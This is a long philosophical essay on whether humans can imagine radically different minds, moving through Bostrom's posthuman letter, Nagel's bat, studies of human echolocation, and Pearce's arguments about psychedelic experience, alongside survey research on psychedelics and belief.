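The philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2012) is less impressed. In *Reinventing Cockaigne*, he compares the letter and similar writings to medieval tales of a land where food rained from the sky. He objects that their exuberant language hides how little anyone knows about being posthuman. He thinks these writings look like descriptions but are really an order to support human enhancement, combined with the promise of a wonderful reward.

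Hauskeller also argues that bright pictures of the future make the present look worse than it is. Once readers have imagined music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above Muzak, Mozart begins to seem inferior. The letter's images of soot and of commuters, whom the posthuman likens to electrons in a circuit, are open to the same complaint. Still, Bostrom does include warnings about the journey, such as the posthuman's advice to go easy on "paradise-engineering" until humans are wise enough to do it properly.

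Andy Miah, who studies science communication, answered Bostrom with *Letter to Utopia, v1.0* (2007), which is addressed to "Dear Posthumanity" and signed "Your Previous Self". He points out that for some people a monotonous commute would be an ideal to work towards. He also can't pick out a best experience. The "ecstasy of love" sounds to him like young love, whereas his own relationship has grown stronger through hardship, and he can't separate the bliss from the difficulties. He would happily do without kidney stones, but would like to keep hardships like those of raising a child.

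Relying on the reader's best memory creates a serious problem for Bostrom's method. A reader whose life has no moments that stand far above the rest has no obvious basis for imagining something better still. Readers who do have such moments may not all imagine the same kind of improvement, since one remembers a prayer and another a mathematical discovery.

Miah is less persuasive when he doubts that anything lies beyond his imagination. He mentions the myth of Icarus, which shows that people imagined human flight long before aircraft existed. But they could imagine flying without knowing how it would feel, and Bostrom's posthuman writes mainly about how its life feels.

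In a postscript, Miah reports that a second letter has arrived, apparently from the posthuman's successors. They write that everything has gone wrong and that anyone who receives a "Letter from Utopia" should ignore it. Bostrom's posthuman is only a possible person, and a possible person from a miserable future could just as sincerely ask us not to create them.

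## Nagel's bat and people who learn to echolocate

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Thomas Nagel (1974) argued that extrapolating from human experience can't tell us even what it is like to be a bat. Decades later, Bostrom asks readers of his letter to extrapolate from their own best moments.

Nagel holds that an animal is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that animal, for the animal itself. Rao applies the same test to machines. In Nagel's sense, "what it is like to be a bat" means how things are for the bat, not what being a bat resembles in human life, such as hang-gliding in the dark.

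Nagel needed an animal that readers would agree is conscious but whose senses differ greatly from ours. Bats are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, though people are less confident about wasps and flounders. Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, or echolocation. A bat makes rapid, high-pitched shrieks, and its brain compares them with their echoes to work out the distance, size, shape, movement and texture of objects. The echo from an insect a metre away arrives after about 6 thousandths of a second.

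Nagel also knew bats firsthand, because they nested in the woodwork of his country house in Pennsylvania. In a preface to the fiftieth-anniversary reissue, Nagel (2024) recalls that one would occasionally get lost indoors. He found these encounters with an alien creature alarming, and he supposes the bat did too.

### What imagining wings leaves out

Nagel argues that imagining yourself living as a bat tells you only what it would be like "for me to behave as a bat behaves". You might picture yourself with webbed arms and poor eyesight, catching insects in your mouth at dusk and spending the day hanging upside down in an attic. But you would still be imagining yourself, and you would probably dislike the taste of moths and wish you could see properly, while a bat presumably finds nothing odd about its life.

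Nagel thinks trying harder to imagine being a bat wouldn't help, because imagination works on material from experience. In imagination you can add to your experiences, take parts away or alter them, but none of them came from sonar. Even if you could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in your present makeup would let you imagine what the later stages would be like. If someone could become posthuman gradually and remain the same person, as Bostrom hoped, Nagel's argument implies that she still couldn't imagine beforehand what being posthuman would be like.

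Nagel thinks we can form a "schematic" idea of a bat's experience from its body and behaviour. Its sonar is a form of three-dimensional forward perception, and it presumably feels some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust. But we can't conceive the specific character of each of these experiences. He also thinks that understanding comes in degrees and gets harder the less the other creature is like us. In a footnote, he notes that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and suggests that someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine a bat's much finer sonar.

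Nagel argues that an experience can have a specific character even if we can't imagine it. He compares us to intelligent Martians trying to understand humans. They might work out only that we perceive things and have appetites, but we know they would be wrong to conclude that our experience had no more specific character than that. We are in the Martians' position with bats, and would be with a superintelligence. It might have an inner life as detailed as ours that no human description could convey, though Nagel's argument gives no reason to think that any particular machine has one.

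### Explaining sight to someone born blind

Nagel's main subject was physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as an electrical discharge, because there is more to lightning than how it looks to us. Science often advances by leaving the human viewpoint behind in this way. But an experience consists of how things are from some viewpoint, so Nagel thinks leaving that viewpoint behind takes us further from what we wanted to explain. He concludes that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true, not that it is false. He compares us to someone who knows nothing of metamorphosis, opens a sealed safe that held a caterpillar and finds a butterfly. That person has good reason to believe the caterpillar became the butterfly, but no idea how.

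At the end of the essay, Nagel proposes an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences, at least in part, to beings that could never have them. We would need one to describe what sonar is like for bats, but he suggests starting with how to explain sight to someone born blind. Telling her that red is like the sound of a trumpet wouldn't help, as anyone who has seen red and heard a trumpet can confirm. Nagel has more hope for describing the structure of perception. She could learn that orange lies between red and yellow, that no colour looks both reddish and greenish, and that the hues form a circle. She would then know which colours look similar to sighted people, but not how any of them looks. Wolfram's description of a mind that relies on smell and has little use for the idea of an object is a small example of this approach.

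### Akins and Dennett

The philosopher Kathleen Akins replied to Nagel in 1993 by looking closely at the neuroscience of bats. According to the Diversity Reading List's summary of her paper, *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, she argues that objective study brings us closer to an animal's experience, whereas Nagel thought it took us further away.

Public Radio East's *Be Like a Bat* (2013) describes research findings on bat sonar. A membrane in the bat's inner ear is especially sensitive to the frequency of returning echoes, much as the centre of the human retina gives the sharpest sight. Bats also adjust their calls to allow for the Doppler effect, the change in pitch caused by movement. Some of their neurons respond to particular delays between call and echo, which correspond to particular distances. Imagining that we had webbed arms would not reveal any of this. These facts concern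 the structure of bat perception, which Nagel hoped we could describe, but they don't settle whether sonar feels like hearing, sight or neither.

Akins also concluded that there may be nothing it is like to be a bat. In *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, Sean Allen-Hermanson explains that she considers bats "boring" because scripts and simple control loops govern their behaviour. He argues that the evidence doesn't support this picture. Even if Akins is right about bats, Nagel could have used dolphins, which also have sonar and have larger brains than ours. But she does give us a reason to doubt Nagel's starting assumption that we can safely credit an animal with experiences because it is a mammal.

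The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that research could answer a surprising range of questions about a bat's experience. He doubted that anything about a creature's experience would remain unknown once we knew what it could perceive, distinguish, remember and react to.

Dennett defended a similar view about Mary, a character the philosopher Frank Jackson invented in 1982. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Most philosophers think she learns what seeing red is like when she first sees a ripe tomato. In *What Imagination Teaches* (2018), the philosopher Amy Kind names Dennett as one of the few exceptions. In his version of the story, Mary's captors try to trick her with a blue banana, but she notices at once because she already knew exactly how she would react to blue and to yellow.

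Dennett is right that we can hardly imagine knowing every physical fact, so our feeling that Mary would be surprised is weak evidence. But his story shows only that she could identify the colour. She might recognise blue from her own reactions and still be surprised by how it looked. Dennett would ask what the look adds to the reactions, and the two sides have never agreed. The dispute matters less than it might seem to writers who want to convey an unfamiliar mind. If Dennett is right, a full enough account of how the mind works would convey it, but nobody has such an account even for a bat.

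### Kind on building up to an experience

Kind thinks that Nagel and others underestimate imagination. In *Bridging the Divide* (2021), she sets out his reasoning in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. We can't directly have the experiences that belong to a perspective other than our own.
2. We can therefore reach them only through imagination.
3. Imagination has to work on material from our own past experience.
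4. When a perspective is vastly different from ours, our past experience doesn't supply enough material.
5. Vastly different perspectives are therefore out of our reach.

Kind rejects the fourth step, mainly because people also apply it to differences between humans, such as race or the loss of a child. She thinks novels and careful listening can help people understand these differences. In this work she grants Nagel's assumption about bats, though she adds in a note that blind people who echolocate are a reason to question it.

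Kind proposes that we can build up to a new experience from related ones, a process she calls imaginative scaffolding. Someone who has loved her parents, her friends and her dog can draw on those experiences to imagine loving a child. A skilled imaginer may even be able to put together the taste of durian from parts of the tastes of other foods. Kind stresses skill because most people try for a few seconds and then decide the task is impossible. She once watched a contortionist fold himself into a small glass box, and points out that we would be wrong to judge what a body can do by our own attempts.

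In *Unlimited Imagination* (The Philosophers' Magazine), Kind applies this idea to bats, using the example of Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who designs cattle-handling equipment by imagining it from a cow's point of view. The cows react as Grandin expects, and Kind takes this as support for the claim that she really did imagine their point of view. Their reactions are good evidence that Grandin can tell what will frighten a cow, but they don't show that she knows what the cow experiences. Nagel's complaint was that we can get an animal's behaviour right without knowing its experience. Nobody can compare an imagined bat experience with the real one, the way new parents can compare the love they imagined with the love they feel.

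Kind admits that new senses are the hardest case, and she is drawn to the view that we couldn't imagine having an electric or magnetic sense. Mary might be able to imagine red if colour experiences have parts she already knows, as an unfamiliar chord consists of familiar notes. Echolocation is more promising, because people with normal hearing already know some parts of the experience.

### Ten weeks of clicking

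In *Human click-based echolocation*, Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021) describe training 14 sighted and 12 blind people to echolocate in Lore Thaler's laboratory at Durham University. The participants were aged 21 to 79, and none used echolocation regularly. They attended 20 sessions of two to three hours over ten weeks.

In one task, participants faced two discs, one above the other, and clicked to find out which was larger. In another, they judged whether a long board was upright, horizontal or tilted to one side. They also used a keyboard to steer through virtual mazes while headphones played clicks and echoes recorded in real corridors. For half an hour in each session, they walked indoors or outdoors while clicking, with an experimenter within arm's reach.

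| Task | Expected from guessing | First session | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the larger disc | 50% | 54% | 79% |
| Judging the board's position | 25% | 38% | 69% |
| Finishing a maze within three minutes | Not given | 62% | 94% |

(The last figure for the mazes comes from session 14, after which the researchers made them harder.)

The first two rows understate the improvement, because the researchers moved the discs or the board further away whenever someone scored at least 90% in two sessions running. In the mazes, the average time fell from 119 seconds to 48. Participants later did about as well in mirror images of the mazes as in the ones they had practised, so they hadn't simply memorised the turns. When they guessed which disc was larger before they started clicking, they never did better than chance, so their success must have come from the clicks.

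The researchers compared the learners with blind experts who had echolocated every day for more than ten years. Three experts averaged 91% with the discs from a metre away, which was better than the learners did. The learners roughly matched the experts in the mazes. Sighted people learned at least as well as blind people, perhaps because they were younger on average.

Three months later, all 12 blind participants reported that they could get around more easily, and 10 said they were more independent. The study had no comparison group that trained in a different skill, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention and encouragement. But many of the examples participants gave were specific to echoes. One man no longer hits his head on an open cupboard door in his kitchen, because he can "just hear it".

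### How echolocation feels

The learners mostly describe objects and places. The man with the cupboard can also hear the steps in front of his local shops from a distance, and a woman uses echoes to find her vacuum cleaner again. Another man said the training was a bit like learning a new language. That fits these reports, since a fluent listener usually notices what a speaker means before noticing the sounds.

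Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, found that blind people with years of experience echolocating could tell when a disc half a metre away had moved by 3 centimetres. This changes the echo's arrival time by less than 0.2 milliseconds. Presumably they perceive a nearer disc and don't notice the delay itself.

An earlier experiment shows how differently people can perceive the same echoes. Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation in Early and Late Blind*, put microphones in the ears of two blind experts and recorded their clicks outdoors in front of a tree, a car or a lamp post. They played these recordings to the experts and to two sighted men, along with versions that had the same clicks but no echoes. The experts identified the objects well above chance. The sighted men perceived no objects.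 They could tell the two versions apart, but said only that they sounded "somehow different". In other recordings, made while the echolocator moved his head, the experts perceived a moving surface, while the sighted men noticed a change in rhythm.

People therefore had very different experiences of the same sounds. Someone who slowed a bat recording until the calls were audible would probably learn as little about the bat's experience as the sighted men learned about the tree.

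During brain scans, the faint echoes increased activity in both experts' calcarine cortex, a region at the back of the brain that handles vision in sighted people. The echoes didn't detectably change activity in the experts' auditory cortex or anywhere in the sighted men's brains. *Retinotopic-like maps of spatial sound in primary 'visual' cortex* (Norman and Thaler, 2019) found that this part of an expert's brain maps the locations of sounds much as a sighted person's maps the locations of things they see. The match was closer in people who were better at echolocating. *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults* (Norman, Hartley and Thaler, 2024) compared scans of 12 blind and 14 sighted people before and after training in echolocation. Across the two groups, the primary visual cortex responded more strongly to echoes after only ten weeks of training.

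It is unclear whether expert echolocators see with sound. Daniel Kish, a blind echolocator who teaches the technique and worked on the study of distance, calls it "flash sonar", as if each click briefly lit up his surroundings. But he lost his eyes as a baby, so he has no memory of sight to compare it with. The scans don't settle the question either, because blind people's visual cortex also responds when they read Braille, which still feels like touch.

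People can even be wrong about which sense they are using. Many blind people used to believe they felt obstacles as a pressure on the face, and the ability became known as "facial vision". In the 1940s, Michael Supa and his colleagues at Cornell asked blind people and blindfolded sighted people to walk towards a board and stop just before they touched it. Both groups could do it with practice, but when the researchers blocked their hearing, they walked into the board every time. So even someone who has an unfamiliar experience may describe it poorly.

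### A human being with sonar

These experiments support Nagel's footnote more than his main text, where he wrote that bat sonar doesn't work like any sense we possess. A human adult can learn a simple form of it in 40 to 60 hours. Kind is right that this training gives the imagination new material. When a trained echolocator tries to imagine clicking a hundred times a second and hearing echoes in enough detail to pick out a moth, she has far more to draw on than someone who has only read about bats.

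But she hears with human ears, which as far as anyone knows have none of the bat's specialisations for echoes, and interprets what she hears with a human cortex that evolved for other purposes. She also keeps her language, memories and plans, so she recognises an echo as a doorway or a bus shelter. She has found out only what it is like for her to echolocate. Nagel saw the same problem with imagining that he had webbed arms, although her echolocation is real.

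The philosopher Simon Evnine distinguishes between what it is like to have a certain kind of experience and what it is like to be a certain kind of creature. Echolocation training offers something close to the first. Evnine doubts that the second exists, even for creatures that have experiences. He begins with T. H. White's novel *The Once and Future King*, in which the wizard Merlin turns the future King Arthur into an animal. Arthur can learn from the adventure because he goes on thinking like a boy. If the spell had removed everything human from him, he couldn't have compared the animal's life with his own.

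Direct experience has the same limitation as a way to understand any other mind. It changes a person's own mind but doesn't put her inside someone else's. After a small change, she learns what a slightly different version of herself is like. A change large enough to make her resemble the other creature might leave her unable to compare her new experience with her old one. After changing back, she would have to rely on memories that her ordinary brain could store and make sense of.

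Researchers can check part of the resemblance between bat and human echolocation by measuring what each detects and confirming that both use echoes. A person who changed her own experience in the hope of learning what it is like to be a superintelligence would have nothing to check the result against.

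## Pearce's blind tribe and the case for psychedelic experience

People who learn to echolocate use a sense they already have in a new way. David Pearce, a British philosopher who campaigns to abolish suffering through biotechnology, is more interested in kinds of experience that belong to none of our senses. He believes there are a great many of them, and that drugs such as LSD and psilocybin (the active compound in "magic mushrooms") offer a glimpse of a few. He thinks people who have never taken these drugs have no idea what they are missing.

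### The tribe and its drug

In a 2009 interview, which appears online as Qualia Computing's *Their Scientific Significance is Hard to Overstate*, Pearce imagines an extraordinarily intelligent tribe of extraterrestrials who are all blind from birth. They have no concept of vision and no sense that they lack anything. Their scientists can predict the behaviour of matter with complete success. Then one of them discovers a drug that gives him what we would call visual experiences, which are chaotic and far weirder than anything he had imagined.

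He now has to tell the others. If he calls the experiences ineffable, the sceptics dismiss him as a mystic. If he borrows words from the senses the tribe does have, he talks nonsense, perhaps about messages from the gods. He can invent new words, but nobody else can check whether he uses them correctly. The tribe's philosophers therefore tell him the words are meaningless, following Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a word needs some public standard for its correct use. He sounds psychotic to the tribe, but sighted readers know that he has found the raw material of the visual world.

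Pearce gave the drug users more difficulties in a later version, *The Dawn of Superspirituality?* (Immortalists Magazine, 2021). The drug doesn't give them eyes, so they are still blind. When it wears off, they can't properly remember their visions, and recordings of what they said sound incoherent even to them. They disagree about what they have found, and they produce no testable hypotheses, useful inventions or great works of art. The elders ban the drug and the movement dies out.

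Pearce uses an analogy to argue that words fall short, and he says it is perhaps the best he can do. This is consistent because, like Bostrom in his line about Mozart and Muzak, he applies a relation from a familiar case to an unfamiliar one. Readers learn how someone could be ignorant of a whole kind of experience without noticing, but not what their own missing experiences would be like.

### An ignorance that doesn't show

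The argument behind the story runs roughly as follows:

1. A mind can be extremely intelligent and still lack a whole kind of experience.
2. Its concepts come from the experiences it does have, so nothing in its picture of the world marks the gap.
3. Reasoning and description can't fill the gap, because they have only those concepts to work with.
4. The only way to find out what the missing experiences are like is to have them.
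5. Our own minds may have gaps of this kind.

The second step has happened to real people, who lacked a common kind of experience all their lives without noticing. In 1880 the scientist Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table and describe how clearly they saw it. Many of the scientists he asked saw nothing, and had always assumed that talk of mental pictures was a figure of speech.

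But Galton's scientists learned from a questionnaire that they lacked mental imagery, without ever experiencing it. So people can sometimes discover that they lack a kind of experience by talking to those who have it, and the fourth step holds only for learning what the experience is like. Pearce's tribe has no sighted neighbours to ask. As far as anyone knows, we also have nobody to ask about the kinds of experience we all lack, which is why he turns to drugs.

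A reader of the interview objected to the third step. The reader suggested telling the tribe that seeing is roughly like feeling a wide surface on which every point has its own mixture of three basic flavours. This would teach them something about how visual experience is organised, which Nagel hoped we could describe, but not how red looks. The reader also asked whether the structure of psychedelic experience is useful for anything, since arrangements of coloured shapes are an excellent way to represent a world of solid objects, while whatever appears in one person's drugged brain may represent nothing.

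That question exposes a weakness in the story. We know that the tribesman's visions matter because our own eyes connect such experiences to the world, which his drug doesn't do. Suppose a second tribe had a drug that caused only confusion. Its users would also talk about gods, disagree with one another and achieve nothing, and its elders would also ban the drug. Nobody in either tribe could easily tell which one they belonged to, and we can tell only because Pearce tells us. He answers sceptics by saying that he isn't equipped to understand what altered states signify, which is honest, but someone in the second tribe could say the same.

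The first tribe could learn more about the drug users' experiences than Pearce allows. Suppose its scientists questioned the users separately, and the users all agreed that one of the new qualities lay between two others, as orange lies between red and yellow. Confusion alone would be unlikely to produce such agreement, and the users' new words would have the public standard that the philosophers demanded. The scientists would then know that the experiences were orderly, but not whether they were useful.

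One man's experience comes close to a test of the story. IFLScience's *Blind musician reports senseblending synesthesia on hallucinogens* describes a 70-year-old man, blind from birth, who took LSD many times as a rock musician in the 1970s and early 1980s. The drugs blended his other senses, distorted his sense of time and left him temporarily unable to speak or understand language. But they never gave him a visual image, and he says he can't imagine what light or dark might look like.

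This is a single case, and blind people's visual cortex often takes on other work, as the scans of echolocators showed. Still, the case suggests that a drug mostly rearranges what a brain has already learned to do. Pearce partly agrees, writing in *Excerpt from David Pearce's 2008 Diary Update* (2022) that learning what it is like to be a bat "entails a hardware upgrade". He proposes growing genetically redesigned neurons that could support new kinds of experience. That may be the more consistent position, but it makes LSD a much weaker tool than the drug in his story.

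### Supersentient descendants

Despite his enthusiasm, Pearce is also cautious about psychedelics. He describes his own inner life as a spiritual wasteland, and he doubts that people who have tried major psychedelics are any smarter on average than people who haven't. He calls many altered states "dross" and says the experiences may overwhelm people or, rarely, damage their brains. Salvia, a psychoactive plant, might easily cause a waking nightmare. He thinks it would be irresponsible to urge philosophers to test their assumptions by taking drugs, and that nobody can explore these states responsibly until biotechnology has guaranteed people's well-being.

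Pearce expects the real exploration to come later. Someone born blind who gains sight as an adult can take years to make sense of what she sees, and he guesses that radically altered states will take millions of years to understand. Our descendants might then be "supersentient", able to move at will among many very different kinds of consciousness, all of them blissful.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), Pearce contrasts these descendants with superintelligent software. He argues that computers had become enormously more powerful since the 1940s but had made no progress towards having experiences. He also rejects the common assumption that consciousness becomes more intense as intelligence grows, like a lamp on a dimmer switch. Agony and blind panic are among our most intense experiences and among the oldest in evolution, whereas thinking in words, a recent human ability, produces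 an experience so faint that we barely notice it. This is a good reason not to infer what a machine feels from its intelligence, and an equally good reason not to infer that it feels nothing.

Pearce's ideal is a "full-spectrum" superintelligence, which would understand minds by experience as well as from outside. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, an excerpt from the same work, he credits it with a "God-like perspective-taking faculty". He doesn't assume that it would favor humans, because a mind that could share the perspective of every animal might not want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on living as they do now.

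It is less clear whether supersentience would make a mind more capable. In Pearce's story, the blind tribe's scientists can already predict everything matter does, so visual experience wouldn't improve their predictions. Pearce could reply that new experiences become useful only after a mind develops a use for them, as happened with vision through evolution. But a computer with a camera can also use light to navigate, and Pearce doesn't think the computer has visual experiences. His superintelligence would know more than Bostrom's about what it is like to be various creatures, but it wouldn't necessarily be better at anything else.

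### James and Paul on experiences not yet had

The psychologist and philosopher William James had reached a similar view after inhaling nitrous oxide (laughing gas). In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), he wrote that normal waking consciousness is only one type, and that others lie all around it, separated from it by "the filmiest of screens". He thought that we may never suspect these other types exist, but that any account of the universe that ignored them would be incomplete.

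James cautioned that the other types of consciousness open a region but "fail to give a map". Under the gas he seemed to see truth at ever greater depths, but if any words survived when he came round, they were "the veriest nonsense". *Knowing and being known*, a paper on psychedelic therapy, quotes his remark that mystical states seem "to those who experience them to be also states of knowledge". James said only that they seem so. He accepted that such states have authority for the person who has them, but he thought nobody else has a duty to accept their revelations uncritically.

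L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience explains why a careful person can't work out beforehand whether to try a psychedelic state. The usual way to decide under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and compare the totals for each option. Suppose a drug gives seven people in ten a wonderful new kind of experience and frightens the other three. You know the probabilities, but if you have never had anything like the wonderful experience, you can't estimate how good it would be, so you have no value to multiply by 0.7.

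Asking people who have tried it is of limited help, because the experience may have changed their tastes, as with the drug that made people delight in counting sand. Paul suggests that you can still rationally choose a new experience if your aim is to find out what it is like, whether or not it turns out to be pleasant.

This suits Pearce, who is driven mainly by curiosity. It also means he can't accuse a philosopher of faulty reasoning for declining the drug, because she may care less than he does about finding out.

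### More minds in the world

If psychedelics reveal something about other minds, they might change people's beliefs about those minds. Nayak and Griffiths (2022), in *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, looked for such changes with an online survey. They advertised for people whose beliefs had changed because of a psychedelic experience, and 1,606 completed the survey. Each person chose the experience that had changed their beliefs most, which had happened eight years earlier on average. They then rated how far they agreed that various things can have conscious experience, once each for before the psychedelic experience, after it and the present.

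Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, improved on this design by questioning people who were planning to take psilocybin. Their recruitment advertisements didn't mention beliefs. The questions about minds were answered by 255 people two weeks before the planned experience, two to four weeks after it, and again two to three months after it. They answered on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

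| Capable of conscious experience? | 2022 survey: share agreeing before and after | 2024 study: average rating before and 2–3 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and other primates | 63%, 83% | 2.10, 2.33 |
| Cats, dogs and other four-legged animals | 59%, 79% | 1.91, 2.11 |
| Insects | 33%, 57% | 0.85, 1.38 |
| Fungi | 21%, 56% | 0.67, 1.11 |
| Plants | 26%, 61% | 0.64, 0.95 |
| Rocks and other natural objects | 8%, 26% | −1.19, −0.90 |
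| Chairs, buildings and other man-made objects | 3%, 15% | −1.63, −1.43 |

(The last change in the 2024 column was too small to be statistically significant.)

The first survey probably exaggerates the effect. Only people who already believed that a psychedelic had changed their beliefs could take part, and they had to remember what they used to think. Only 80% said they would have agreed before the experience that they themselves were capable of conscious experience, while 97% agreed afterwards. It is hard to believe that one person in five really doubted this. Some may have come to understand the question differently, or described their old views as more limited than they were.

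In the 2024 study the rises were small, about half a point for insects and less for everything else. Other beliefs hardly changed, including views on whether the mind is purely physical. Of the 657 people who answered a question about religion, 24.4% were atheists before taking psilocybin and 25.4% were two to three months afterwards.

Even these small rises may partly reflect who stayed in the study. Of the 1,159 people who answered the first round of questions about minds, only about a fifth completed all three rounds, and people whose views had changed may have been more willing to continue. The study had no comparison group that took no drug. Most participants had used psychedelics before, which could have hidden larger changes, and ratings did tend to rise more among first-time users.

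Even if the changes are real, they don't show that the new beliefs are true. Insects may well have experiences, and someone who came to think so after taking psilocybin could be right. But the ratings rose for almost everything that had room to rise, from chimpanzees to rocks. If a thermometer starts to read higher in everything you put it in, the thermometer has most likely changed. A drug that helped people detect minds would presumably make them surer that some things have minds and more doubtful that others do.

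Panpsychists, who think that everything has some form of consciousness, could reply that all the new ratings are closer to the truth. They need a separate argument, because a drug that only made people more willing to attribute minds to things would produce the same results. Nayak and Griffiths themselves write that holding such lasting beliefs is no evidence for or against their truth.

### Beings met on DMT

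Some people believe that they have met another mind, usually after inhaling DMT, a fast-acting psychedelic whose effects often last about ten minutes. Davis, Clifton and colleagues (2020), in *Survey of entity encounter experiences occasioned by inhaled N,N-dimethyltryptamine*, asked 2,561 people online about their most memorable encounter of this kind.

Most of them thought that the being was conscious, intelligent and benevolent, lived in a real but different dimension, and continued to exist after the encounter. They most often called it a being, guide, spirit, alien or helper. Although 41% had felt fear, the most prominent emotions were love, kindness and joy. More than half of those who had been atheists said they no longer were. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's announcement, *Fundamental Perception of Reality Altered After Using Psychedelic DMT*, 80% said their fundamental perception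 of reality had changed.

The survey included only people who had met a being, so it can't show how common such meetings are. Davis and colleagues also warned that people with bad experiences may have been less likely to answer it, according to PsyPost's *Reports of positive encounters with autonomous entities after taking DMT*. *Phenomenology and content of the inhaled N, N-dimethyltryptamine (N, N-DMT) experience* gives a better idea of how common the meetings are. Beings appeared in 45.5% of the 3,778 accounts it covers, which DMT users posted on Reddit over ten years.

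DMT users seem to meet beings from familiar stories and social roles, much as Ward's students drew aliens by altering animals they knew. In the Reddit accounts, 17% of the encounters involved deities, 16% aliens, 9% creatures such as reptiles or insects, and 6.5% jesters. About a third involved a companion, teacher or guide. Local custom also influences who appears. People in the western Amazon who drink ayahuasca, a brew that contains DMT, take part in ceremonies meant to introduce them to nature spirits and ancestors, and they often meet them.

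*Computational spirits* (Mago, Deane and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation based on prediction. The brain predicts what it is about to perceive, and it normally predicts the effects of its own activity well enough to recognise them as its own. Psychedelics make perception less predictable, so the brain may attribute some of what it perceives, including things it produced itself, to someone else. The paper takes no position on whether the beings are real, but if its model is right, the encounters would feel the same even if the beings did not exist.

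Some of what users report could be checked. In the 2020 survey, 69% said they had received a message and 19% a prediction about the future. A prediction is useful evidence if someone writes it down before the event and counts failures as well as successes. In 2007 the computer scientist Marko Rodriguez proposed a stricter test: asking a being for the prime factors of a long number. The user couldn't work them out in ten minutes, but an experimenter who had made the number by multiplying two primes could check the answer at once. Nobody seems to have published a success. A series of correct answers would be very hard to explain if the beings were imaginary, but a failure wouldn't prove that they are, since they might be bad at arithmetic or uninterested in it.

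### The feeling of having understood

The strongest reason people give for trusting what they learned on a drug is often that it felt true. Yaden, Johnson and colleagues (2021) note in *Psychedelics and Consciousness* that perceptions in psychedelic states can feel more real than ordinary life.

Psychologists can produce a mild form of this feeling without drugs. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) showed people claims such as "people's core qualities are fixed" and gave them an anagram to solve at the same time. The 3,000 participants rated the claims as truer when they had solved the anagram with a sudden "aha" moment. The satisfaction of solving the anagram had apparently carried over to the claim. In a second experiment with 1,564 people, this happened only when the claim and the aha moment occurred at the same time.

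*The Aha! Glow* (2026) reports that, across several kinds of puzzle, answers that come with a sense of insight are more often right than answers people reach step by step. But puzzles have correct answers, and the solver's mind has been working towards one. When a drug produces the sense of insight directly, the mind may not have done any such work.

The problem is particularly serious when a revelation concerns someone's own past. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship*, a paper about therapy, gives the example of a woman with a scar on her hand. Under a psychedelic, she becomes convinced that her mother, now dead, burned her with a cigarette when she was a baby. The memory feels true, but nobody can check it, and believing it may change how she sees her whole childhood. *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (2019), a theory of how psychedelics act on the brain, suggests treating such experiences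 as "psychologically real", meaning that they fill a gap in a person's understanding. That may be sensible in therapy, but it doesn't establish whether her mother burned her.

People on psychedelics also often feel they recognise a place or state they have never encountered. *Psychedelics trigger a bizarre memory paradox* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of this by David Wyndham Lawrence of the University of Toronto and two colleagues. Lawrence had noticed the pattern while reading thousands of accounts of DMT experiences. The writers described impossible geometry and unearthly beings, then said the experience felt like coming home.

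Of 800 survey respondents who had used psychedelics, 91.5% had felt this familiarity at least once. For 41 of them, it happened the first time they took a psychedelic. The researchers also asked about cherished memories and ordinary déjà vu, and the psychedelic feeling differed from both. People who have déjà vu usually know that the situation is new, whereas most respondents thought the psychedelic familiarity was genuine. About half reported lasting emotional or spiritual changes as a result. The researchers recruited through email and social media, and people who had felt something striking were probably keener to answer, so 91.5% may be too high.

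Some of the 41 may have been reminded of a dream or of early childhood. But in an earlier laboratory experiment by one of Lawrence's colleagues, people who took psilocybin or a similar drug were more likely to feel that they had already seen emotionally charged pictures that were new to them. They also remembered fewer details of the pictures they had seen. If a drug can produce a false sense of recognition, it may also produce a false sense of discovery. This weakens the testimony of users who say they know they have found something important. It weakens the testimony of the drug-takers in Pearce's tribe too, even though they are right.

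### Tripping over the cat

Raymond Tallis, a philosopher and retired doctor who has never taken a psychedelic, thinks that users forget how much a trip depends on the ordinary world. In *Pharmaco-Metaphysics?* (2025), he points out that Aldous Huxley, who wrote a famous book about taking mescaline, began his first trip by appointment at 11 a.m. on 3 May 1953, with his wife and a psychiatrist looking after him. People in ordinary states of mind had made the drug and worked out its effects. Tallis also imagines a man on psilocybin who feels himself dissolving into the One, then trips over the cat, falls downstairs, breaks his leg and needs help from people who still believe in separate selves and physical objects.

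This is an effective answer to anyone who takes a psychedelic and then declares the everyday world an illusion, but it is less effective against Pearce. His tribesman could trip over a cat too, since the drug doesn't let him see it, but he would still have had visual experiences that the rest of his tribe had not. Tallis also argues that people have to decide whether an experience was a revelation or a hallucination by testing it against what they know from outside it, and this does apply to Pearce.

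The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Tallis quotes, takes a position between them. He calls the grander conclusions people draw from psychedelics "epistemologically vacuous". But he thinks first-hand knowledge of altered states would shatter consciousness researchers' everyday assumptions about experience and give them new ideas for theories. They would still have to test those ideas in the usual way.

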